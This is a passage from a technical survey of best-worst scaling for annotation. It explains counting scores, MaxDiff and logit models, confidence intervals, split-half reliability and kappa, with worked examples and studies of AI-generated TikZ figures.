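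*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) used the 0–1 range for foresters' descriptions of wildlife in Bavaria in 1845. Each description appeared in eight tuples, and language models picked the descriptions in each tuple that implied the most and the fewest animals. The description of the European adder, which "does indeed appear but just not that often", scored 0.44. On the original scale that is -0.125, or one more worst pick than best picks in eight showings. The score gives only the adder's place among the sampled descriptions, though a reader who saw it alone could mistake it for a rough estimate of how common adders were.

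Some 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales don't come from this conversion. Sawtooth Software computes scores on a 0-to-100 scale with a statistical model and a non-linear formula, then adjusts them so that the scores of all the items add up to 100. An average item among 20 therefore scores 5, not 50.

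## When is a statistical model better than counting picks?

A BWS score is a share of picks, and it doesn't account for which other outputs were in the same tuples. A statistical model can account for them, but it needs an assumption about how annotators choose. The usual assumption is that each output i has an underlying value, vᵢ, which annotators perceive with some random error. Under this assumption, two annotators can disagree about the same four outputs, and they mix up outputs with close values more often than outputs with distant ones.

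These errors show how far apart the items are. If every annotator always found the true best and worst, the picks would reveal only the order of the items. In *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, Orme (2018) simulated 750 respondents who made errors while judging nine items with unevenly spaced values. A logit model, the standard model of noisy choice, recovered all nine values to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. The simulated errors followed the distribution that the logit model assumes, so this shows that the calculation works when the assumption is true. Real annotators' errors may not follow that distribution.

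### The MaxDiff model

Under the MaxDiff model, the chance that an annotator picks b as best and w as worst is

P(b, w) = exp(v_b − v_w) / Σ exp(vᵢ − vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the tuple. A 4-tuple has 12 such pairs. If all four items have the same value, each pair has a chance of 1/12, and the further apart two items are, the likelier the annotator is to pick them. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, write the same model with ratios of positive numbers, which become differences on taking logarithms.

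Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. Write Z for the sum in the denominator. The logarithm of the probability of one answer is v_b − v_w − log Z, and adding this up over all the answers gives

log-likelihood = Σ (Bᵢ − Wᵢ)vᵢ − Σ log Z

where Bᵢ and Wᵢ are the numbers of best and worst picks that item i received. The second sum depends on the values and on which tuples the annotators saw, but not on what they answered. The answers enter only through best picks minus worst picks, so once the tuples are fixed, these differences carry all the information that the model uses. Statisticians call them sufficient statistics. Louviere and colleagues credit the proof to a 2005 paper by Marley and Louviere, and conclude that researchers can simply use the counts.

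In the six-annotator example from the previous section, best minus worst was 3 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and -4 for D. Six other annotators could produce the same four differences while never picking C and picking A as best four times and as worst once. The fitted values would be identical for both groups.

At the best fit, each item's expected score under the model equals its observed score. Writing xᵢ for exp(vᵢ), S for the sum of the x's and R for the sum of their reciprocals, this condition is

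scoreᵢ = (R·xᵢ − S/xᵢ) / Z

The right-hand side increases with xᵢ, so within one tuple the model always ranks the items in the same order as counting does. This also holds for a system design if each system has a single value for all prompts.

Only differences between values matter, so the table sets C to 0. Its last two columns come from variants of the model.

| Output | BWS score | MaxDiff value | Best first, then worst | Closed-form value |
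| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | -0.67 | -1.25 | -1.26 | -1.61 |

With the MaxDiff values, the most likely answer is A as best and D as worst, with a probability of 36%. A's expected counts under the model are 3.23 best picks and 0.23 worst picks from six annotators. The actual counts were 3 and 0, so best picks minus worst picks is 3 in both cases.

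The "best first, then worst" column assumes that annotators choose the best of the four items and then the worst of the remaining three. *Best, worst, and Best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (De Palma and Kilani, 2023) notes that most software packages fit this version but call it MaxDiff. Best-minus-worst counts aren't quite sufficient here, because the denominator for the worst pick depends on which item the annotator picked as best. The ranking of items in the example stays the same, but the sequence of choices may matter more elsewhere. *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* reports that allowing for it changed the practical conclusions of a national survey about hair care.

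The closed-form value, log((1 + score)/(1 − score)), can be calculated without fitting a model. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2014) proposed this kind of solution in *Best-Worst Scaling in analytical closed-form solution*. Marley, Islam and Hawkins (2016), in *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling*, found that it fitted the overall choices in several datasets better than normalized best-minus-worst scores did. But the formula only stretches the scale towards its ends, so it never changes the order of the items.

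In balanced designs, the choice between counting and a statistical model hardly matters. Louviere and colleagues asked 420 Sydney residents about six weekend destinations, with each destination appearing five times and each pair appearing together twice. The estimates from several regressions lay almost on a straight line when plotted against the counts. *Comparing consumer preferences for sustainable dairy activities among countries* used 11 items, and its count scores correlated above 0.99 with the results of three logit models.

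### Where counting fails

Sufficiency means that a researcher can recover the model's values from the counts and the list of tuples. Sorting items by their counts can still give the wrong order, because two items with the same count can have different values if they were compared with different items.

A figure with a value of 0 has an expected score of 0.46 if annotators always see it with three figures valued at -1, but -0.46 if the other three are valued at 1. A model can correct for this difference if other tuples connect the two sets of other figures. If nothing connects them, neither the model nor counting can distinguish a strong figure shown with strong ones from a weak figure shown with weak ones.

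Orme gives this as the main argument for logit over counting, and adds that counting loses essentially nothing in a perfectly balanced experiment. The problem can affect pool designs and also studies in which researchers add a new system to only some of the tuples.

Unequal appearances are easier to fix. In a survey about the quality of marketing journals, Louviere and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to sets of questions, so some journals appeared more often than others. To correct for this, they multiplied each journal's counts by the average number of appearances divided by that journal's number of appearances. Dividing by the number of appearances, as the BWS score does, has the same effect. But the score doesn't show how many appearances it is based on, and a 0.5 from 4 appearances is much less certain than a 0.5 from 80.

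With very few judgments, the plain MaxDiff model does worse than counting. If all six annotators pick A as best, every increase in A's value makes their answers slightly more probable, so there is no best-fitting value. The closed-form formula also fails, because it divides by zero. Counting still gives A a score of 1. The model also has no best-fitting values when A and B share all the best picks and C and D share all the worst ones. Such patterns are common with four or six annotators per prompt, so researchers can't rely on fitting the plain model to one prompt at a time.

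Neither method handles polarizing outputs well. X, from the previous section, got three best picks and three worst picks. The fitted MaxDiff model predicts only about 1.4 of each, because it uses only the difference between the two counts.

### Regularization, borrowing and tournaments

Regularization keeps the fitted values finite by adding a penalty for values far from zero. Suppose all six annotators pick A as best and D as worst. A penalty equivalent to assuming that values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 puts A at 1.63 and D at -1.63. With an assumed standard deviation of 2, they are at 2.71 and -2.71. The order stays the same, but the distance between A and D depends largely on the strength of the penalty.

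Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, studied this problem in assessment, where judges usually compare items two at a time. They found that the most common penalty can substantially bias the estimates under adaptive scheduling, where earlier results determine which items are compared next. Anyone who matches outputs adaptively to save annotation effort should therefore test the penalty on simulated data first.

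A hierarchical Bayes model learns how strong the penalty should be from the data, by estimating many related sets of values together. Market researchers use it to estimate each respondent's preferences while borrowing information from the other respondents. Orme's 2009 paper compared it with simpler methods on the 287 respondents from the previous section, who judged 15 items in sets of five. Each method used 12 questions per person to predict the answers to three others, a total of 1,722 picks:

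| Method | Picks predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Counting | 63.0% |
| Logit, each person separately | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 64.2% |
| Guessing | 20% |

Orme warns that hit rates are a blunt measure because quite different models can get similar scores. The average logit values were also closer to the hierarchical Bayes values than the counts were. Still, the improvement is small given how much more complex the models are. The dataset was nearly balanced, so it wasn't a hard test for counting.

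Borrowing information across respondents helped more in Orme's 2018 paper, where 350 people judged the populations of nine European countries. Orme checked whether each person's average scores for the three largest, three middle and three smallest countries came out in the right order. The order was right for 80% of people with hierarchical Bayes and for 72% with a separate logit model for each person. Orme concedes that borrowing is probably cheating on this test, since other respondents' answers help put each person's countries in order.

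For generated figures, the natural model would share information across prompts. It would treat each output's value as its system's average plus a deviation for that prompt, and would shrink large deviations that rest on only four or six answers. This could give better estimates for single outputs, but a researcher who wants only the system ranking has less to gain.

Tournament-style scoring treats the five pairs settled by each answer as matches. Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for more surprising results. With the usual chess formula and a step size of 30, the default for *elo* in the R package bwsTools, an item gains 15 points for beating an equally rated item, 23 for beating one rated 200 points higher, and 7 for beating one rated 200 points lower. This corrects for opponents' strength without fitting a full model, but the ratings depend on the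 order of the matches. *Why rate when you could compare?*, which used Elo on paired images judged for physical strength, therefore averaged the ratings over 100 orders.

Geoff Hollis developed scoring algorithms for much larger sets of items. *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs* (Hollis, 2018) reports that they consistently beat earlier ones in simulations and experiments with thousands of items. Value scoring usually did best, though the best method depends on the noise, the design and how the true values are spread. In value scoring, an item gets a 1 for each pair it wins and a 0 for each pair it loses, and the algorithm repeatedly moves the item's estimated value towards these results.

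The gains shrink when there is plenty of data. In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) applied five scoring methods to judgments of 1,040 words on four properties, such as pleasantness and concreteness. They chose the method whose scores best predicted how quickly people recognize the words. Value scoring did best for three properties and the closed-form formula for the other, but they call the differences "quite marginal" and say that any of the methods would have been adequate. Each word was shown roughly 70 to 110 times, so the study doesn't show how the methods compare at six showings per word.

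More sophisticated scoring can't make up for too few judgments. *Adding volition to word processing* used value scoring to measure how useful people find 80,000 English words and expressions. With six observations per item, the scores were still coarse, and scores from three separate batches of six correlated at only 0.57. Using all 18 observations gave much finer scores.

When the same systems appear on every prompt, counting picks is enough to rank them, and a model mainly changes the spacing between their scores. When the pool is uneven, a regularized model is better, and comparing its results with the counts is a useful check. If the two disagree about an item, the first thing to look at is the items it was compared with.

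### Is one system really better than another?

Both counts and fitted values come from a sample of prompts and annotators, so a system's lead may be due to chance. Suppose a system is shown 600 times and annotators pick it as best 40% of the time and as worst 20% of the time, which gives it a score of 0.20. If the 600 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.03. But if six people judge each tuple, their answers tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, the 600 answers give about as much information as 240 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 0.05.

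The function described in bwsTools' *Analytical Estimation of a Multinomial Logit Model for Best-Worst Scaling* calculates confidence intervals from three totals per item (showings, best picks and worst picks), so it cannot account for which answers came from the same person or concerned the same prompt. The sample-size rule that Louviere and colleagues cite also assumes independent respondents. It requires 510 respondents for a 95% chance that all the estimated shares lie within 0.05 of their true values, and collecting 100 answers from each of six people does not meet that requirement.

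The systems' scores also depend on each other, because the scores in a tuple sum to zero. If four systems' scores have equal variance and every pair is equally correlated, that correlation is -1/3. The standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is then about 15% larger than it would be if the scores were independent.

A one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the means of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. With four systems and 100 prompts, it treats the 400 scores as four independent groups, but the fourth score for each prompt follows from the other three, so only 300 are free to vary. As a result, when the systems are equal, the test statistic is about a third too large on average, and the test finds differences too often.

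Adding the prompt as a factor in the ANOVA mostly fixes this. The prompt averages are all zero, so the factor explains no variation, but it reduces the residual degrees of freedom from 396 to 297, which is the right correction if every system's scores vary equally. Often they don't. In the 2023 study by Belouadi and colleagues, for example, GPT-4's scores were widely spread.

A simpler approach is to subtract one system's score from the other's on each prompt and analyze the differences. In the three-prompt example, B's score minus A's was -0.33, 0.83 and -0.17. The average is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.36, so B's lead is weak evidence that B is better.

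Resampling does the same job with fewer assumptions and can allow for the annotators too. Where every annotator judged every prompt, it works like this:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the systems' outputs for a prompt together.
2. Draw annotators in the same way, and take all of each drawn annotator's answers to the drawn prompts.
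3. Recompute the system scores and the gap between the two systems of interest.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

With only three prompts, we can list all 27 possible draws of prompts. B leads in exactly the 19 that include the second prompt.

Resampling prompts accounts for the chance that other prompts would have favored a different system, and resampling annotators does the same for the choice of annotators. Resampling only the prompts is risky if, for example, two of the six annotators love colorful figures and one system uses a lot of color, because their taste then favors that system on every prompt. With four annotators, only 35 different draws are possible, so the interval is rough. Resampling both can also make the interval somewhat too wide when individual answers are very noisy, because the noise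 is counted twice.

A comparison of two scores should use a confidence interval for the difference between them. Louviere and colleagues treat journal scores as different if they are 5.5 points apart, which is twice a standard error of 2.73. If 2.73 is the standard error of a single journal's score, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 3.9, and the threshold should be about 7.7.

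A permutation test instead measures how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if the two systems were interchangeable. The researcher randomly swaps the two systems' scores within each prompt and recomputes the gap. With three prompts, there are eight ways to swap or keep the scores of A and B, and all eight give a gap of at least 0.11 in one direction or the other. Four systems make six such comparisons, so testing each at the 5% level would produce a false alarm too often. A simple but strict correction is to divide the 5% by six, which means requiring a p-value below about 0.8% for each pair.

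## How is split-half reliability computed, and what does it show?

Split-half reliability (SHR) is the correlation between two sets of scores for the same outputs, each computed from half of a study's annotations. Researchers use it to estimate how stable the scores are because few can afford the surest test, which is to run the study again with new annotators. Psychologists have long used the same method on questionnaires, where each half contains different questions, whereas in BWS each half normally contains different answers to the same questions.

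### The procedure

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compute SHR in four steps:

1. Divide the answers to every tuple at random into two halves.
2. Score every item twice, once from each half.
3. Correlate the two lists of scores with Spearman's rho.
4. Repeat with new random halves, 100 times in their case, and average the correlations.

*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), a BWS study of how close pairs of sentences are in meaning, repeats the split 1,000 times. An odd number of answers can't be split evenly. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017), which covers the tweets from the pool-design example, had three answers per tuple and put one or two in the first half and the rest in the second. Saif Mohammad's web page *Best-Worst Scaling aka Maximum Difference Scaling (MaxDiff)* has a free script for the calculation.

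In the first scoring example, six annotators judged outputs A, B, C and D. These individual answers would produce the totals given there:

| Annotator | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | D |
| 2 | A | D |
| 3 | B | D |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | D |
| 6 | C | B |

Suppose annotators 1 to 3 form one half and annotators 4 to 6 the other. Each output now has three showings per half.

| Output | Score, 1–3 | Rank | Score, 4–6 | Rank |
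| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | 0.33 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | -1 | 4 | -0.33 | 4 |

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. B and C tie in the second half, so each gets rank 2.5, the average of 2 and 3. Subtracting the average rank of 2.5 gives -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the first half and -1.5, 0, 0 and 1.5 for the second. The products of the paired values add up to 4.5. The squares add up to 5 for the first half and 4.5 for the second, so rho = 4.5/√(5 × 4.5), or about 0.95.

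That split gave a high value by chance. Six people can form two groups of three in ten ways. Two of the ten splits give 0.95, another two give only 0.11, and the average is 0.54. A researcher who split the annotators only once could have reported 0.95 or 0.11, which is why the fourth step matters.

### From one prompt to a whole study

One prompt's four scores are too few for a meaningful correlation. If two annotators in a half pick exactly opposite items, all four scores in that half are zero and rho is undefined. Researchers therefore pool the prompts and compute one rho between the halves. With 100 prompts and four systems, each half has 400 output scores. Belouadi and colleagues divided all their annotations into two sets in this way.

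If everyone picked at random, SHR would be close to zero, because neither half would help predict the other. It would usually be closer to zero with more items. On a single prompt with no ties, the two halves would rank four outputs identically one time in 24, and rho would be at least 0.8 one time in six. With 100 prompts, a single random split would usually give an SHR within about 0.12 of zero.

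A correlation well above zero therefore shows that the annotators share some standard for judging the outputs.

### Splitting answers or splitting people

The procedure above splits each tuple's answers separately, so an annotator's answers end up in both halves. Another approach is to split the annotators, keeping all of each person's answers in one half. Xu, Cui and colleagues (*TRIG*, 2026) did this in a study where 24 people compared pairs of real and generated images and chose the one with the more realistic texture. They divided the participants into two groups of 12, ranked the image sources separately for each group, and repeated this 2,000 times.

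In a system design where every annotator judges every prompt, splitting the answers prompt by prompt and splitting the annotators give nearly the same average SHR for individual outputs, because each annotator judges an output only once. The two methods can differ a lot for system scores. Suppose again that an annotator loves colorful figures and system B uses a lot of color. If the researchers split answers prompt by prompt, this annotator's taste raises B's score in both halves, so the halves agree partly because they share an annotator. Splitting the annotators limits the effect of that taste to one half.

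Pool designs have this problem even for single items, since one annotator may judge the same item in several tuples. Splitting by annotator better tests whether a new group of annotators would produce similar scores.

Repeating the split adds little when there are few annotators. Four annotators can form two pairs in only three ways, so 100 repeats mostly recalculate the same three values. With 24 annotators, there are 1,352,078 ways to form two groups of 12.

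Another option is to split the test items. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, divides the source instances at random and fits its preference model to each half. This tests whether the result depends on which items were chosen. A figure study could do the same by computing system scores from two random sets of 50 prompts, although with four systems this would compare only four pairs of scores.

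### Correcting for half the data

Each half contains only half the answers, so its scores are noisier than the published scores. SHR therefore understates the reliability of the published scores. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* and *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), a BWS study of emotion words, both describe their SHR as a lower bound for this reason.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much higher the reliability of the full scores is:

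reliability of full scores = 2r/(1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. An SHR of 0.60 becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

The formula 2r/(1 + r) follows from treating a score as a true value plus random error. Let S be the variance of the true values across outputs and N the variance of the error in each half. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the correlation between the halves is r = S/(S + N). Averaging the halves keeps the true values and cuts the error variance to N/2, so the reliability becomes S/(S + N/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r).

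Revelle and Condon's tutorial for psychologists, *Reliability from α to ω*, uses "split-half reliability" only for the corrected value and treats the correlation between the halves as a step towards it. Many BWS papers use the name for the uncorrected correlation, including Belouadi and colleagues, Kiritchenko and Mohammad, and *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related*. Xu and colleagues report both, with a median correlation of 0.917 and a corrected value of 0.957. Comparing SHR across papers therefore requires checking which value each one reports.

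A more general version predicts the reliability of an average over K annotators from the correlation r between two single annotators:

reliability = Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r)

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies this version to a panel of five language-model judges. The paper states the main assumption, that added annotators are interchangeable with the existing ones, meaning equally reliable and equally correlated with the rest. Because its judges came from different companies, the paper treats the result as an upper bound. A panel of four experts and two crowdworkers would violate this assumption more severely.

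The formula also strictly applies only to ordinary correlations, and *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that it is only approximate for rank correlations such as Spearman's rho. Even so, it fits Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data well. Their BWS scores reached a correlation of 0.95 when each half had 3 annotations per term. From this, the formula predicts 0.98 for halves with 10 annotations per term, which matches what they found.

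Researchers can either average the correlations and then correct the average, or correct each split's correlation and then average. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the second method as the usual practice in comparing AI models with brain recordings. For the six annotators above, the first method gives 0.70 and the second gives 0.65. In a study with hundreds of outputs, the correlations vary less between splits, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

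The square root of the corrected reliability is the highest correlation that an automatic metric could be expected to reach with the human scores, given the noise in those scores. With a reliability of 0.75, that ceiling is 0.87. The ceiling can be higher than the correlation between the two halves, because a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, two random halves of the respondents correlated at 0.35 on one measure involving ideology, while a language model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47, which does not mean that the model understood people better than people do.

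### What else moves the number

It's tempting to read SHR as a grade for the annotators' care, but several other things affect it.

The number of annotations has the largest effect. Suppose two single annotators always correlate at 0.30, where each gives an output 1 for a best pick, -1 for a worst pick and 0 otherwise. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts these values for a system design:

| Annotators per tuple | SHR | Reliability of the full scores |
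| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Every row of the table assumes equally reliable annotators. The Spearman-Brown formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the correlation between two single annotators from a reported SHR, which makes studies of different sizes easier to compare. For similarity to a caption, Belouadi and colleagues report an SHR of 0.60 with four annotators, and *TikZero* reports 0.68 with six. Both correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.4 between two single annotators, so the two extra annotators would roughly account for the higher SHR in *TikZero*.

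This is also why fixed cutoffs don't mean much. *Ruddit* (2021), a BWS study of how offensive Reddit comments are, treats an SHR above 0.8 as substantial. *SemRel2024* (2024), which scored sentence pairs in many languages, reports values from 0.64 to 0.96 and calls them all high.

SHR also depends on how much the items differ. Revelle and Condon define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that isn't error, so it falls when the true values are closer together, even if the error stays the same. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results, 418 phrases containing a modal verb, such as "might" or "should", had an SHR of 0.96, but the positive phrases alone had an SHR of 0.89 and the negative ones 0.83. The annotators and most of the answers were the same, but each subset covers only part of the scale. Four strong systems that produce similar figures will also have a lower SHR than three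 strong systems and a very weak one.

An easy item in every tuple can raise SHR a lot. Suppose each tuple contains a human-made figure that all four annotators pick as best, and that they pick the worst of the three machine-made figures at random. Although they agree only that the human-made figure is best, SHR over many prompts still comes out at about 0.62, or 0.76 after correction, because that figure always ranks at the top in both halves.

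Belouadi and colleagues included a human figure in every tuple of their caption task, so the 0.60 they report can't by itself show that annotators agreed about the three systems. They got a similar value on the task without a human figure, which is better evidence. Xu and colleagues checked whether real photographs affected reliability by recomputing it on different sets of sources. The corrected value was 0.969 with both sets of real photographs included and 0.937 with generated images only. The drop is small, but their participants had made 4,800 comparisons. A BWS study with a human figure in the tuples should likewise report SHR for the systems alone.

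Ties usually lower SHR, and they are more common when each half has only a few answers. In the example above, the two halves never rank any two items in opposite orders, but rho is 0.95 instead of 1 because B and C tie in only one half. *Baby Bear* (2024), a comparison of rating scales for product reviews, breaks ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. In this example, that would give a rho of 1 half the time and 0.8 the other half, for an average of 0.90. The tie rule can therefore change SHR by a few hundredths even when the annotations stay the same.

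In a pool design, SHR can also miss error from the chance grouping of items into tuples. Both halves contain answers to the same tuples, so an item that happened to be grouped with weak ones gets an inflated score in both, which makes the scores look reliable. This matters for Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding that 1N, 1.5N and 2N tuples were equally reliable for the same number of annotations. With fewer tuples, scores depend more on chance groupings, but SHR computed within tuples can't detect this. Assigning whole tuples to one half or the other would reveal it. A system design with one fixed set of systems avoids the problem.

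A small study gives only a rough estimate of SHR, even if researchers repeat the split many times, because every repetition reuses the same answers. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that its reliability statistics were unstable with 20 prompts per skill but settled with 30, and that they stabilized at four to five annotators. Xu and colleagues report a split-half correlation ranging from 0.767 to 0.983, but because every split uses the same answers, that range shows only how much the choice of split matters. Results from a new set of 24 participants could differ by more.

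### Agreement on the picks themselves

Another measure of consistency is how often two annotators make the same pick. Some of this agreement happens by chance, since two people picking at random from four items choose the same best item 1/4 of the time. There are 12 possible combinations of a best and a worst item, so they match on both picks 1/12 of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

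Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two annotators pick the same best item in 70% of the tuples and chance agreement is 25%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of them and allows for missing answers. *The emotions that we perceive in music* (2019), a study of listeners' agreement, defines alpha as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Annotators disagree on a BWS pick when they make different choices, but for ratings, researchers can also make larger gaps count for more. The software paper *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) labels values between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and those between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", but advises that the right threshold may depend on the context.

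Haider and colleagues used BWS on the 1845 wildlife reports from Bavaria and measured kappa between people and language models. Seven German-speaking postgraduates each annotated one of two sets of 50 tuples, and three models answered the same questions. The table gives the average kappa for each kind of pairing.

| Pairing | Best pick | Worst pick | Both picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human and human | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
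| Human and GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Human and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Human and Ministral-8B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The two larger models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and the small Ministral-8B did worse.

The lower values in the last column don't indicate extra disagreement, because they count only matches on both picks. A kappa of about 0.60 means that two people made the same best pick roughly 70% of the time, and likewise for the worst pick. If the two picks were independent, people would match on both about 48% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.44, very close to the observed 0.43. A kappa for both picks is therefore not comparable with a kappa for one.

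The researchers suggest that the worst description was easier to identify than the best, probably because of their data. Agreement between pairs of people barely supports this (0.60 against 0.59), although agreement between people and GPT-4 does support it. With only 50 tuples, a single kappa of this size has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could explain much of the variation between pairs of people, which ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 on the best pick.

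Kappa and SHR can look very different on the same data. Among the six annotators in the worked example, pairs made the same best pick 27% of the time, barely above chance, and the same worst pick 40% of the time, yet the average SHR was 0.54. One reason is that kappa treats all mismatches alike. If one person picks A as best and another picks B, that counts the same as if the second had picked D, which most people thought the worst, but the two cases affect the scores very differently.

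*Word Affect Intensities* and *Ruddit* argue that standard agreement measures are unsuitable for judging BWS annotations. When two items are nearly equal, annotators should disagree about which one ranks higher, because that disagreement gives the items similar scores. A study with many such pairs would have a low kappa even if every annotator worked carefully.

(Ratings have a version of this problem. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored the coherence of written justifications on a scale from 0 to 10. They were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but alpha was -0.043, because nearly all the scores lay close together.)

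The other reason is that SHR describes averages, which become more reliable as annotators are added, while kappa and alpha describe individual annotators. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports both individual and average reliability for people who graded language-model answers from 0 to 4. Alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, below the level usually considered reliable, which is a problem only if someone will use a single person's grade. The reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802, about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for a panel of three.

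Kappa is still worth reporting for BWS. It doesn't rise just because a study hired more annotators, and a value near zero on tuples with obvious differences would suggest that annotators misunderstood the question.

### What a high SHR can hide

Annotators who share a bias agree with each other. For example, the experts in the study by Belouadi and colleagues slightly favored figures containing text from the caption. This preference raises the scores of these figures in both random halves of the experts, so it doesn't lower SHR. A preference for the top-left figure would have the same effect if every annotator saw the items in the same order.

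A low SHR is more informative than a high one. The crowdworkers in that study disagreed among themselves, so the problem would have shown up in their SHR. But if they had all judged the figures by neatness, they would have agreed well with each other and still differed from the experts. Only an outside standard, such as expert judgments or check questions with known answers, can reveal that kind of error.

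This matters more when the judges are language models. In the biodiversity study, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each other more than either did with people. Haider and colleagues suggest that the task may be easier for the models than for humans, or that the models may be similar to each other. If they are similar, a panel of such models could have a very high SHR and still be no closer to what people think.

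Averaging can also hide real differences of taste. Suppose 60 crowdworkers judge figures from systems A, B, C and D. On every prompt, 40 of them pick A as best and B as worst, and the other 20 pick the reverse. A's system score is 0.33 and B's is -0.33. If the researchers split the answers to each tuple at random, SHR is about 0.93, because almost every half contains more people who prefer A. The ranking is stable, but a third of the crowdworkers hold the opposite view, and two crowdworkers chosen at random make the same best pick only 55% of the time.

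The example is artificial, but annotators often disagree when asked which output they prefer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read responses before choosing between them, reported an alpha of only 0.25.

Revelle and Condon suggest comparing the best, average and worst possible splits of a questionnaire, a check that also works for annotators. For one 24-item scale of extraversion, the corrected reliability was 0.81 for the best split, 0.73 on average and 0.42 for the worst. They take such a wide range as a warning that the scale measures more than one thing, in this case sociability and impulsivity. In BWS, the equivalent warning is a split of the annotators into two groups whose scores barely correlate.

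With six annotators, researchers can list all ten splits and look at the lowest correlation. With 60, random splits would almost never put all 20 dissenters in the same half, a split that would lower the correlation between the halves to -1. Researchers can look for dissenting groups more easily by correlating each annotator's picks with every other annotator's and checking for people who agree with each other but not with the rest. If such groups exist, separate scores for each group describe the results better than a single average.

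## What has the method found about generated figures and graphics code?

Belouadi and colleagues (2023), *DeTikZify* (2024) and *TikZero* (2025) all used BWS to judge figures that models drew by writing TikZ code. Jonas Belouadi was first author and Steffen Eger a co-author of all three, and the acknowledgments thank some of the same colleagues for help that included the human evaluation. The studies are therefore better read as one research group's experience with the method than as three independent tests of it.

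### Pictures, not programs

Annotators in these studies compared pictures without seeing the code behind them, and faulty code can still produce a decent picture. *DeTikZify* counted a run as successful whenever it produced a picture, even if LaTeX reported errors. For one figure in the paper's human evaluation, GPT-4V used an undefined arrow style. Its attempt to improve the figure kept that error and added invalid symbols to two loops. Someone editing the figure later would run into these errors, but annotators could not see them in the picture.

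Belouadi and colleagues came closest to evaluating the code in a side experiment. They had fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, on captions and TikZ programs. One kept the name LLaMA, and the other, CLiMA, also received an encoding of the caption from CLIP, the neural network behind CLIPScore. The human-made programs were about twice as long as those of the two fine-tuned models, which were about twice as long as GPT-4's. To find out whether shorter code meant simpler or worse pictures, the researchers ran an extra round of BWS in which one annotator judged complexity and four judged quality.

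| Source of the figure | Average length of code (tokens) | Complexity (0–1) | Quality (0–1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 917 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLiMA | 423 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA | 420 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 187 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Complexity closely follows code length, though this is one person's opinion. The quality scores mostly show that people draw better than all three models. GPT-4 comes last, as the researchers note, but the three models' scores are within 0.02 of one another, and with 400 answers per system, chance can easily produce a gap that small. The SHR for quality was 0.68, which the researchers take as a sign that annotators agree on what quality is. The annotators may agree, but every tuple contained a human-made figure, and agreement on that figure alone can produce an SHR of about 0.6.

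### The three studies

The main 2023 evaluation used 100 captions from a test set of 1,000 figures. Both tasks compared CLiMA, LLaMA and GPT-4 with a fourth entry. This was the human-made figure in the caption task and a version of CLiMA given that figure as input in the other task. Four experts from a pool of ten judged each task.

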